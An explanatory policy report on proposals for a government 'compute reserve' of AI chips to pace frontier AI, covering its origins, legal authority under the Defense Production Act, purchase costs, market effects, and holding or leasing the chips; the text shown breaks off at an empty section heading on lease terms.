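# Compute reserves: a government stockpile of AI chips used to set the pace of frontier AI

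## What a compute reserve is and where the idea comes from

A compute reserve is a proposed public body that would buy much or all of the supply of advanced AI chips and decide, at regular reviews, how many to release to companies. It would do this to set the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The people running the reserve would hold chips back if they thought AI was advancing faster than society could cope with, and release more if they thought the risks were under control. No government appears to run such a body, and the fullest statement of the idea takes up a couple of pages in a 2024 paper.

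"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Developers install tens of thousands of these chips and connect them so they can work on a single model. For more than a decade, models have tended to improve as developers used more compute to train them. A developer who cannot get enough chips has to train a smaller model, train more slowly, or find a more efficient method.

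### Why chips are a possible point of control

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to ration any of these. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that compute is the easiest to govern, largely because chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Amazon announced a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each group of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A site like that needs permits and a large grid connection. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build a data centre underground or hide it inside another industrial plant, and that a satellite image of the building doesn't show which models run in it.

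Chips are also excludable, which in economics means that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network or the power. Algorithms are not excludable in this way, because a method is very easy to copy once it is public. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Officials already count AI chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a national total for half a year of export approvals. Nobody could produce such a figure for algorithms or talent. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes draft American rules whose conditions tighten as orders reach 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. A bare count can mislead, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one, but officials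 can convert the count into an amount of computing power using the chips' measurable specifications (operations per second, memory and connection speed).

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. A compute reserve is conceivable only because there are so few suppliers. Buying most of the world's wheat would mean dealing with millions of farms, but a public body that wanted most of the world's advanced AI chips could start by approaching a handful of companies.

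### The 2024 proposal

Sastry and colleagues bring up the reserve as a less blunt alternative to a legal cap on the number of AI chips that makers may produce each year. One or more governments would buy most or all of the cutting-edge chips from the leading makers at fair market value, so the makers would still have a reason to build new plants. While the reserve held the chips, it could earn back some of the cost by allowing their use for work that does not push the frontier forward, such as graphics rendering or lower-risk AI projects. It could release chips by reselling them or by leasing computing time on them, and it could turn away unvetted large buyers. At regular reviews (every six months, in the paper's example), the operators would look at how well developers and society had dealt with the risks so far and decide how many chips to release next. Other countries would have a reason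 to join because the reserve would be the main or only source of advanced chips.

As evidence that this is feasible, Sastry and colleagues cite the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil producers' cartel OPEC, and central banks, all of which try to control the supply of something important. They list policy options without recommending any, and the nineteen authors "vary significantly in their views" of which would be desirable.

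Sastry and colleagues also describe drawbacks. A reserve might give too much power to its member countries or to the officials who run it. It would add to the demand for chips and so probably raise the price of compute, although such a large buyer might be able to negotiate lower prices if the law allowed. Governments would have to spend a great deal of money up front. The chips would lose value in storage as better ones came out, and governments would lose much of their money if the operators could not earn enough from the chips in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues also point out that societies rarely give policymakers the power to speed up or slow down an entire technical field, and they leave open whether doing so would ever be wise.

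A footnote in the same paper lists three limits on what even a well-run reserve could do. It would slow AI progress but not reverse it, because total compute would keep growing. It would not affect the chips that users already have, and it would not directly affect algorithms or data.

A reserve that takes only new chips can slow or stop growth in the compute people use, but it can't reduce that compute except as old chips fail. Suppose users already run 100 units of compute and makers produce another 40 over some period. If the reserve keeps 30 of the new units, users have 110. If it keeps all 40, they still have 100, minus whatever is lost as old chips fail. The effect on algorithms is less clear. A chip shortage might push researchers to look harder for ways to get a better model out of the same chips, but it could also hold them up, because they need chips to run experiments. Sastry and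 colleagues say only that a reserve might affect other inputs such as algorithms "indirectly", and do not say in which direction.

### Stockpiles for the government's own use

Much of the more recent talk about national reserves of computing power is about chips that a government would own in order to use them, rather than to set the pace of frontier AI.

In November 2025 a senior OpenAI executive suggested that the government might have a role in financing AI infrastructure. The next day the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied in a post that he wanted federal guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. In the same post he endorsed a "strategic national reserve of computing power", on the condition, quoted by PC Gamer, that it should benefit the government and not private companies. CIOL (2025) quoted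 him imagining that governments might "offtake a lot of computing power and get to decide how to use it". Altman was writing about who should pay for public computing and who should gain from it, though his words, read literally, would also cover a compute reserve, since a government that decides how to use its chips may decide to leave them idle. He was unlikely to be asking for a way to slow AI development, given that The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* put OpenAI's own infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

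On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote to four congressional leaders in favour of a version of the idea that he called "strategic compute". The government would have chips, data centres, energy and technical staff ready to run frontier models whenever national security required it, but he did not suggest withholding chips from anyone. He compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil stock that the US government keeps against supply disruptions, though he acknowledged that the two differ. Because models improve within months and new hardware takes much longer to install, he worried that defenders may still be preparing for the last jump in capability when the next one arrives. He cited Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as a good example of the approach, since researchers there could run OpenAI's o3 model because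 the machine was already in place.

OpenAI's name is attached to both ideas, which makes them easier to confuse. The 2024 paper listed the company as an affiliation for five of its nineteen authors, but carried no endorsement from any employer.

Lehane cited a New York Times report from four days earlier about a chip shortage at the intelligence agencies, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). According to officials in the report, the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for the agencies. Part of the money was for facilities that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. The newest versions of ChatGPT required those chips, and the CIA, the NSA and other agencies on classified networks had too few to test or use the models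 properly. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. In the meantime, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner.

### One purchase, two aims

A government could serve either aim with the same purchase. If it bought 100,000 chips from next year's production, private developers would get roughly 100,000 fewer for now, because chip plants take years to expand. This would be true whether the government wanted to run models for its intelligence analysts or to slow the frontier. A large enough strategic compute programme would therefore slow the frontier even if that was not its purpose. A compute reserve could also lend its chips to government agencies, and this might count as work that does not advance frontier AI, so long as the agencies only ran existing models.

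Beyond that, the aims differ. Strategic compute has to be in use, or ready for use at short notice, and Lehane wanted it to be "refreshable", so the agencies would keep buying the newest chips and have little reason to give any up. A compute reserve has to be able to release its chips, or it can only slow frontier AI down. The choice of building may determine early on whether the chips can be released, because classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary networks and have stricter security, and a private developer could hardly rent time in one. An agency also needs only enough chips for its own work, while a compute reserve needs a large enough share of the whole market's supply to affect the pace of frontier AI. And a spy agency can buy in secret, whereas a reserve whose decisions moved the chip market would probably have to announce them.

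The harder conflict is over motive, because a government that relies on frontier models for its defence wants the next one soon. Lehane's argument depends on getting each new model to defenders quickly. If the same officials controlled the reserve, they would have a reason not to use it to slow development. Or they might slow only others, by withholding chips from private developers and using them for their own frontier project. The warning by Sastry and colleagues about excessive power seems most serious here.

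### Ball's account and his objections to compute controls

Few other writers have discussed a pace-setting reserve. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, described one in a single sentence of *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The "Compute Reserve" he described, run by one or more governments, would operate like a central bank and adjust the compute available to the world market as policymakers saw fit. Ball counted this among the more ambitious forms of compute governance and did not assess it separately. He objected to compute controls in general, drawing mostly on the American restrictions on chip exports to China that began in October 2022.

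Ball conceded that officials can see hardware more easily than software and that the export controls had worked reasonably well. But he argued that restrictions lead to smuggling, which governments then widen the restrictions to stop. By his account, the American controls grew in a little over two years from a narrow list of products for China into rules on large data centres and advanced chips in every country. China meanwhile redoubled its investment in its own chip industry. Ball considered a rival supply of chips inevitable and thought the controls would lose their force abroad once it existed. He also objected to monitoring devices inside chips, which he saw as at best a government-mandated security hole and at worst a means of surveillance. He cited the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through the access that the law requires for police wiretaps.

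Some of this applies to a compute reserve better than the rest. A reserve that buys chips directly from the factory has less smuggling to police than an export-control agency, at least until it resells them. If it leases the chips and keeps possession of them, it can control access from outside and has less need for a monitor inside them. The worry about rival chipmakers applies fully and may be stronger, because a reserve would give frustrated buyers everywhere, not just in China, a reason to pay for an alternative. Ball also put gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that is close to right, AI could still progress considerably even under a complete freeze on new chips.

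On domestic controls, Ball disagrees with the idea behind the reserve. He called it "senseless, of course" to limit or deny compute to the domestic economy, which a pace-setting reserve would do deliberately. He gave no argument for this, and anyone who fears that AI is outrunning safety work will not accept it. Earlier in the same paper, he made a more substantial case against a central AI regulator. He expected it to become a chokepoint where doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups with something to lose from AI would lobby for delay. A body that controlled most advanced chips would be a prime target for such lobbying. Ball also noted that Congress had underfunded the office that enforces the export controls despite support from both parties, which is a bad sign for a body that would need far more money.

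### Official proposals up to December 2026

No government seems to have proposed a pace-setting reserve by the start of December 2026, although a minor bill could easily have escaped notice. American lawmakers have taken up other ideas. In spring 2026, four senators reintroduced a bill to make permanent a public computing resource for researchers, educators and students (FedScoop, *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*). Its sponsors want to widen access and speed up research. A House discussion draft in June dealt mainly with standards, safety incident reporting and limits on state laws (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). After the November elections, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that both parties were pushing for tighter controls on chip exports.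 Such controls restrict which countries can buy American chips but don't limit how many domestic developers can buy.

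## Buying the chips: how many, from whom, by what authority and at what cost

Four American companies design most of the chips that a compute reserve would want. Two of them, Nvidia and AMD, are mainly in the business of selling chips, and a public body could order from either one directly or through a firm that builds servers around the processors. The other two, Google and Amazon, design AI chips (TPUs and Trainium, respectively) chiefly for their own data centres and rent out time on them to cloud customers. A reserve could rent this capacity too, even just to leave it idle. But it could not rent the TPUs that Google keeps for training its own models, and those chips matter most for setting the pace of frontier AI.

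Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at more than 90%, but they counted only GPUs, which excludes TPUs and Trainium chips. Their figure therefore overstates how much of the supply a reserve would control by dealing with Nvidia alone. The overstatement would probably grow once the reserve started buying, because companies that couldn't get Nvidia's chips would try to rent TPUs instead, and Google would have good reason to order more.

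TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of all four companies, so its factories are the one place where a buyer could reach nearly the whole supply. But TSMC makes chips its customers have designed, and it can't sell TPUs to a reserve without Google's consent. A reserve could pay TSMC for production capacity and then either make deals with the designers or leave the capacity unused. Leaving it unused would amount to paying for a production quota.

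Much of next year's supply already has a buyer. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers reached $390 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The latest increase came mostly from multi-year memory contracts, and Nvidia expects $203 billion of the total to fall in its next fiscal year. A reserve that placed its first order this winter would wait behind many earlier orders unless it had the legal power to have its own filled first.

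### The bill

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. Buying half of a year's sales would cost a reserve about $215 billion. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, including networking, that would buy a little over four million chips.

The cost of buying half the flow is rising quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had risen 21% in three months, so the same calculation one quarter earlier would have given about $178 billion. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). If data centres keep their 93% share of that, half the flow will soon cost about $242 billion a year. These figures overstate the price of the chips alone because they include some networking equipment and ordinary processors, though a reserve that planned to lease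 out its chips would need the networking too.

Including AMD, Google and Amazon in the estimate takes guesswork, because a chip that Google makes for itself has no sale price. Buying half of all four companies' chips would cost about $269 billion a year if the other three companies' chips are together worth a quarter as much as Nvidia's, and about $323 billion if they are worth half as much.

A fair price for a TPU is also unclear. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so it spent roughly 25 cents to make what it sold for a dollar. Google avoids paying that margin when it uses its own chips. A reserve that paid Google only what the chips cost to make might get a lot of computing power for its money, but Google would ask, with some justification, for the price of the Nvidia chips it would have to buy as replacements.

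Buying half of Nvidia's flow would cost a fifth of the defence spending bill that House appropriators proposed for fiscal year 2027, which Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* put at $1.07 trillion. That is about 24 times the $9 billion that the White House approved for chips for the intelligence agencies. The reserve could earn part of this back later, less whatever value the chips lose in storage.

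### Ordinary procurement

The simplest legal route is for Congress to appropriate the money and for an agency to buy the chips under ordinary contracts. In December 2026, agencies cannot use this route for new programmes. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The law funds the government until 11 December and forbids agencies to start any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). It also bars the Defense Department from raising production rates above the 2026 level (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026).

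This law has several exceptions to the ban, including one that lets the Pentagon spend up to $2.853 billion on national security systems. That would cover a little over 1% of the $215 billion. Congress may pass full-year budgets in December or another stopgap into early 2027, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A second stopgap would probably keep the ban on new projects, so a reserve would have to wait for a full-year budget or get an exception far larger than those in the present law.

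### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two powers that look useful for building a reserve. Title I lets the president require a company to fill a government order before its other orders. Section 303 of Title III lets the president buy industrial resources and critical technology "for Government use or resale". Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argued that a president could use both powers to acquire GPUs for a publicly owned cloud service without waiting for Congress to fund one.

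The Defense Production Act appears to be in force at the start of December 2026. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of part of the stopgap law, moved the date to 11 December, and the law Congress passed contains a division with the same title. In October the president used Section 303 again, this time for petroleum production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). He probably could not have done so if the power had lapsed.

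Congress will probably renew the Act, as it has at least 53 times. But it let the powers lapse for most of a year from October 1990 and again in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If the government plans to buy chips for a reserve over several years, it needs a firmer legal basis than a ten-week extension.

To use Title I, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. To use Section 303, he must find that the item is essential to national defence, that industry would not supply enough of it without government action, and that a purchase is the most cost-effective and practical remedy. Purchases above $50 million to meet any one shortfall also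 need an act of Congress. The president can waive the Section 303 requirements in a national emergency, or if he determines that a shortage would severely impair national defence. Presidents of both parties have regularly waived them.

A president can waive Congress's approval, but that doesn't provide any money. The fund that pays for Title III purchases can carry over at most $750 million from one year to the next, on top of whatever Congress has newly appropriated. Nvidia's data-centre business currently takes in that much in about 15 hours. Dodge expected the fund to buy thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have made a useful public cloud in 2024 but would barely affect the market. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes in fiscal 2027, but that is only a seventh of the cost of half the flow, and the department wanted it for things like chemicals,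 minerals and munitions. A priority order under Title I moves the government up the queue, but the government still has to pay for the chips.

Title III money may go only to "domestic sources", which the Congressional Research Service describes as businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. This seems to exclude TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It might include Nvidia, a Californian company, but an opponent in court would point out that its chips come from Taiwan.

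### Would slowing AI count as national defence?

The Act's broad definition of national defence includes "stockpiling" and the protection of critical infrastructure. A government lawyer could argue that a compute reserve is a stockpile, and that holding chips back protects power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks that the next generation of models might make possible.

Past uses of the Act would help the lawyer's case. Dodge notes that the Biden administration used it to deal with a shortage of baby formula in 2022. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that the Trump administration turned to it in 2026 to lower fuel prices, though experts doubted the plan would work. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of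 both parties.

In all of these cases, though, the government wanted more of something. Title III is headed "Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply", and Section 303 is meant to create, maintain, protect, expand or restore industrial capabilities that defence requires. A president who used it for a compute reserve would have to declare that the country was dangerously short of AI chips, then store the chips or at least keep them from the companies that most wanted them. The president might answer that steady government orders help to maintain the chip industry. This may be the best legal argument available, but it relies on orders that would also lead the industry to build more capacity, which works against the slowdown.

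The Act easily covers a purchase for the government's own use, such as the strategic compute that OpenAI proposed, but using it to buy chips only to slow private developers seems like a big stretch. Such a purchase might survive for a while, since the Act leaves most of the findings to the president, but a programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars would attract lawsuits from companies with the money to fund a strong legal challenge.

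A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031. It would require only notice to Congress, rather than a separate act, for purchases over a new threshold of $100 million. But it would abolish the waivers and confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026.

### A new statute

A reserve of any size would therefore need its own law. The law would have to state that slowing frontier AI is one of its purposes, so that officials didn't have to pretend they were fixing a shortage. It would have to provide money for several years at a time, or let the reserve borrow, because chipmakers plan much further ahead than an annual budget covers. It would also have to cover chips that are not for sale, such as Google's TPUs, which Google doesn't have to hand over under either ordinary procurement or Section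 303. A statute could require Google to sell a share of them, with the compensation the Constitution requires when the government takes property.

H.R. 7688 would let the government buy critical minerals, or commit to buying them, from businesses in NATO countries and other major allies. Congress could write a similar clause for chips, which could let a reserve sign contracts directly with TSMC for production at its factories in Taiwan.

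### How many chips a purchase takes from other buyers

If a reserve buys a thousand chips, private users may lose fewer than a thousand, because the purchase raises the price and leads makers to produce more. The number they lose depends on how strongly their demand responds to price compared with the makers' supply.

Before the reserve enters the market, private buyers take all the chips that makers produce, a quantity Q. When the reserve buys a small number R, the price rises until private demand plus R equals supply. Suppose a 1% price rise cuts private purchases by e_D percent and raises output by e_S percent. A rise of x percent then cuts private purchases by e_D × x percent of Q and raises output by e_S × x percent of Q. The reserve's chips come from these two sources, so R is (e_D + e_S) × x percent of Q, and the fraction taken from private use is e_D/(e_D + e_S).

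The table applies this to a reserve that buys chips equal to 5% of the original supply. The elasticities are illustrations, not measurements.

| e_D | e_S | Price rise | Fall in private use | Rise in output | Chips lost to private users per 100 bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% | none | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 20 |

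With fixed supply, each chip the government buys leaves one fewer for other buyers, whatever the demand elasticity. This is probably close to the truth over a single six-month review cycle, since Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain "highly inelastic" and new plants take years to build. Over several years, supply responds more and the lower rows become more realistic. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so the industry can grow quickly, but the revenue figure doesn't separate higher prices from higher output.

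### Does paying the market price keep factories coming?

The formula supports the claim by Sastry and colleagues that it does, and suggests that chipmakers would have more reason to build than they do now. With e_D = 1 and e_S = 2, two thirds of the reserve's chips would not otherwise have been made, and the other third would have gone to private users.

The extra capacity would also outlast the purchases. If a new administration closed the reserve after five years, the plants built to supply it would still be running, and private developers could buy their entire output. Developers might then have more chips each year than if the reserve had never existed, even before anyone released the stockpile.

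Makers would know this could happen and might build less because of it. A chip plant takes years to pay for itself, so TSMC would not want to build one to supply a programme that the next president could cancel. Building less would strengthen the slowdown, but only because makers did not trust the government to keep buying. The government can't easily promise the industry steady growth while relying on it not to expand.

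A reserve could probably pay well below today's market price without putting new factories at risk, if it could get Nvidia to accept. Most of that price goes to Nvidia, but TSMC builds the factories. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, according to Mint. If the reserve paid a third less per chip, Nvidia would still have a gross margin of about 62% on those sales and could pay TSMC as much as before.

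### The reserve's effect on its own bill

Buying half the supply would raise prices much more than the purchases in the table would, and the $215 billion estimate leaves out this increase. If supply is fixed and e_D stays at 1 at every price, the price must double before private buyers halve their purchases. A reserve that paid the new price would spend about $430 billion a year on its half of Nvidia's output. "Fair market value" could mean the price before the reserve started buying or the price afterwards, a difference here of $215 billion a year.

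If supply can grow, the price rises less, but the reserve also reduces private users' supply by less. With a supply elasticity (e_S) of 2 and a reserve that always buys half of output, the price rises 26% and output rises 59%, so private users get only 21% fewer chips than before. The reserve still spends about $430 billion a year because it buys many more chips.

A reserve's bargaining power would depend on whether chipmakers had other customers, and today they have plenty. If the reserve offered Nvidia a third less than the going price, Nvidia could sell the same chips to a cloud company the next day. Dodge suggests that officials could use a law that lets the government use patented inventions without the owner's permission to negotiate a discount on GPUs, or even try to make the chips themselves. The threat to make them would be weak, since the government has no plant that can produce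 chips like Nvidia's.

If the law instead makes the reserve the only buyer, it can recover some or all of its spending by reselling chips. Suppose it buys Nvidia's whole output at the old price, for $430 billion a year, keeps half and auctions the rest. If the price elasticity of private demand (e_D) is 1, the auction price is double the old one, so the auction brings in $430 billion and the chips the reserve keeps cost it nothing. Makers still receive the old price, so they have no extra reason to expand, which also removes the problem of added supply. If private demand responds more strongly to price, with e_D = 2, the auction brings in about $304 billion and the reserve pays the remaining $126 billion or so.

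A reserve that bought every chip could cost the government much less to run than one that bought half, with private buyers paying the difference through higher prices, much as if the government had put a heavy tax on compute. The 2024 proposal left open whether to buy most or all of the chips, and that choice may decide whether the government can afford the scheme. The scheme would also depend on stopping chipmakers from bypassing the reserve. A law could forbid American companies to do so, but it would be harder to enforce abroad.

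### Who goes without

When the price of chips doubles, a university department with a fixed budget can buy only half as many, while a large AI company can raise more money, sign a longer contract or design its own chips. The formula gives the number of chips that private users lose, but not which users lose them. They may well be users like the university department rather than the frontier developers whose pace the reserve is meant to set.

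Suppose frontier developers cut their purchases by only 0.5% when the price rises by 1%, because they are racing each other, while everyone else cuts theirs by 2%. If the reserve's buying raised the price by 10%, frontier developers would buy about 5% fewer chips and everyone else about 20% fewer. The reserve would hardly slow the work it was meant to slow, and most of its chips would come at the expense of hospitals, start-ups and university laboratories.

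Nvidia earned $47.5 billion in the October quarter from AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises, compared with $60.1 billion from the largest cloud operators, so the first group is a large part of its business. Priority orders could hurt some of these customers badly. Dodge quotes a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that using the Act for semiconductors could take supply from makers of lifesaving medical equipment who were already short of chips. A reserve could protect such users by selling them chips at the old price, but it would have to identify them and check that they didn't resell the chips to the developers it was trying to slow down.

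## Holding, leasing and selling the chips

A compute reserve can keep its chips in boxes, install them in a data centre and leave them idle, or install them and let people use them for work that doesn't advance frontier AI. If the trend of the past few years continues, the chips' falling value will be by far the largest cost of holding them in all three cases.

### What a year of waiting costs

If a chip costs $40,000 without networking and the cost of buying the same performance halves every two years, an equally good new chip will cost about $28,300 after one year. The reserve's chip will then have lost about $11,700 in value. If the government pays 4.5% interest on the purchase price, that adds $1,800. A million idle chips would therefore cost about $13.5 billion a year.

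Chips have recently improved a little faster than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 with what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose by about 45% a year, or 49% after inflation. At 45%, the $40,000 chip loses about $12,400 of its value in its first year, and holding a million idle chips for that year costs about $14.2 billion with interest. Holding half of Nvidia's yearly flow, $215 billion of chips and networking, for a year would cost about $76 billion if the networking loses value as fast as the chips.

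The rate of loss varies widely over time. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The same $40,000 chip would have lost about $2,300 in a year at the slow rate and $20,000 at the fast one. To save money, a reserve would release chips just before a new generation arrived, but Nvidia's launch dates are a poor guide to whether a release is safe.

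This method values a chip at the cost of replacing its performance, but buyers have paid more than that. Epoch AI estimates that a new H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. Under the formula, its value would have fallen by more than half.

Rents for older chips fell steeply and then rose again. Mihir Kshirsagar's *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025) put the H100 at $2.10 an hour in December 2025, down from a peak above $8. Kshirsagar expected older chips to keep losing value because each new generation does more work per watt, and because the companies able to house used chips are mostly the ones trying to sell them. Demand then grew faster than he expected. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge,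 With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has leased some A100s, a chip from 2020, into 2029, its chief executive told investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Newer chips have done better still. The data firm Silicon Data valued Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at 58% above its original price after a year on the market, according to UDN's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%*. If a $40,000 chip did the same, a reserve that had kept it in storage would be more than $21,000 ahead after interest. The data are rough, though both available estimates show rents rising. Silicon Data puts the increase in B200 rents at about 30% between January and mid-September, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*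 reports 120% for the year so far, a figure that came from another data firm by way of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. SemiAnalysis attributes part of the tightness in the market to memory chips, whose contract prices were heading for four or five times their level a year earlier, making new servers more expensive. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so it misses the recent rise and may overstate how fast chips have lost value since.

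A reserve would be unwise to budget for gains like these, because its own withholding would cause some of the scarcity and its releases would end it. If the price elasticity of private demand is 1, releasing enough chips to raise supply by a quarter lowers the price by 20%. Kshirsagar's argument was a poor forecast for 2026, but it seems about right for a large release, which would put many older chips on the market at once. The worst case for the budget is a slump in demand for AI, which would leave the government with millions of chips that few people wanted and little reason to have withheld them.

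### Boxes, idle racks and working racks

Boxed chips need almost no power and only an ordinary, well-guarded warehouse, but once released they need data centres with enough power to run them. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt site with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so a million would need roughly 2.1 gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If nobody had prepared the space, four six-month review cycles would pass between the decision to release the chips and the first useful computation, and on the 45% trend the chips would lose more than half their value in the meantime.

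Few companies would leave two gigawatts of data-centre capacity empty in case the reserve decided to release its chips. They would more likely fill the space with chips from a maker outside the scheme. Storing chips in boxes therefore suits small quantities, or a sale to buyers who have finished a building and can't find chips for it.

Installing the chips removes most of the delay but costs much more. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at about $50 billion, and Elon Musk at $30–50 billion. Huang sells the chips and Musk rents out capacity, so neither is neutral. If their figures include the chips, a site for a million chips would cost $62–104 billion, including $40 billion for the chips. Interest on the rest would be $1–2.9 billion a year. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour,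 electricity would cost about $1.5 billion a year at full load, or $0.3 billion with the chips idle, if idle chips draw a fifth as much power.

| How the reserve holds a million chips | Yearly cost before any rent | Buildings and power | From release decision to usable compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed | about $14.2 billion, plus storage | a warehouse now, 2.1 GW on release | weeks or months if space is ready, about two years if not |
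| Installed but idle | $15.5–17.4 billion | 2.1 GW reserved, little of it in use | days |
| Installed, on permitted work | $16.7–18.6 billion | 2.1 GW in use | the notice period in the lease |

The table leaves out staff, repairs, the ageing of the building and servers, and the effect on others of tying up 2.1 gigawatts. Where grid connections are scarce, a reserve that fills them with idle chips further slows private developers, who could have used those connections. This may suit the reserve's purpose, but it will be hard to justify to a town that wants the power.

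Keeping chips idle does little to extend their useful life. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) reports that Google shut down its last P100s nine years after that chip's launch and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, in both cases while the hardware still worked. At one American research cluster, staff replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The H100 rate seems to rest on just two failed cards, but even at that rate, replacements for a reserve of a million chips would cost only about $330 million a year. Nvidia also stops updating its software for old chips, whether or not they have been used, and did so for the V100's generation after about eight years.

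So the financial case for renting out the chips is strong. If tenants rented them for 80% of the hours in a year, a rent of about $2.40 to $2.65 an hour would cover the costs in the last row of the table. Silicon Data's rent index for the B200 was $5.73 in mid-September. But that is what customers pay for all kinds of AI work, and a reserve would have to turn away the most eager customers.

### Lease or sale

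When the reserve releases chips to frontier developers, it can sell or lease them. A sale brings in cash at once, and the buyer provides the building and the power. But the reserve loses control of the chips it sells, so if officials regret the release six months later, they can only hold back more of the new chips.

Leasing the chips lets the government change its mind later, but it also has to do the work of a cloud company. It must keep engineers on call, handle complaints about outages, and guard the site against foreign intelligence services. It could own the chips and pay private firms to run them, but those firms would depend on the tenants' goodwill and have little motive to report violations by tenants.

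Frontier developers would want a very different lease from the one the reserve would prefer. SemiAnalysis found that AI companies dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, often for sites of 50 or 100 megawatts. Many of these contracts are for "bare metal", meaning that the customer's engineers control the machines directly and the owner supplies little or no software that could show how they are used. A reserve that reviews its policy every six months would want short leases and a way to see what its chips are doing. If it signed a five-year lease without a right of recall, ten reviews would pass before it got the chips back. By then, on the 45% trend, they would be worth about 16% of what it paid, so the lease would have much the same effect as a sale.

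Customers accept short leases when chips are scarce. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon can take the chips back at very short notice. According to Multiplayer.it, SpaceX rents out its capacity only for short terms because it can renew at higher prices. A reserve could impose tough conditions in such a market, but when chips are plentiful it would have to cut its rents or lose tenants to lessors with fewer rules.

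### What the lease would need to cover

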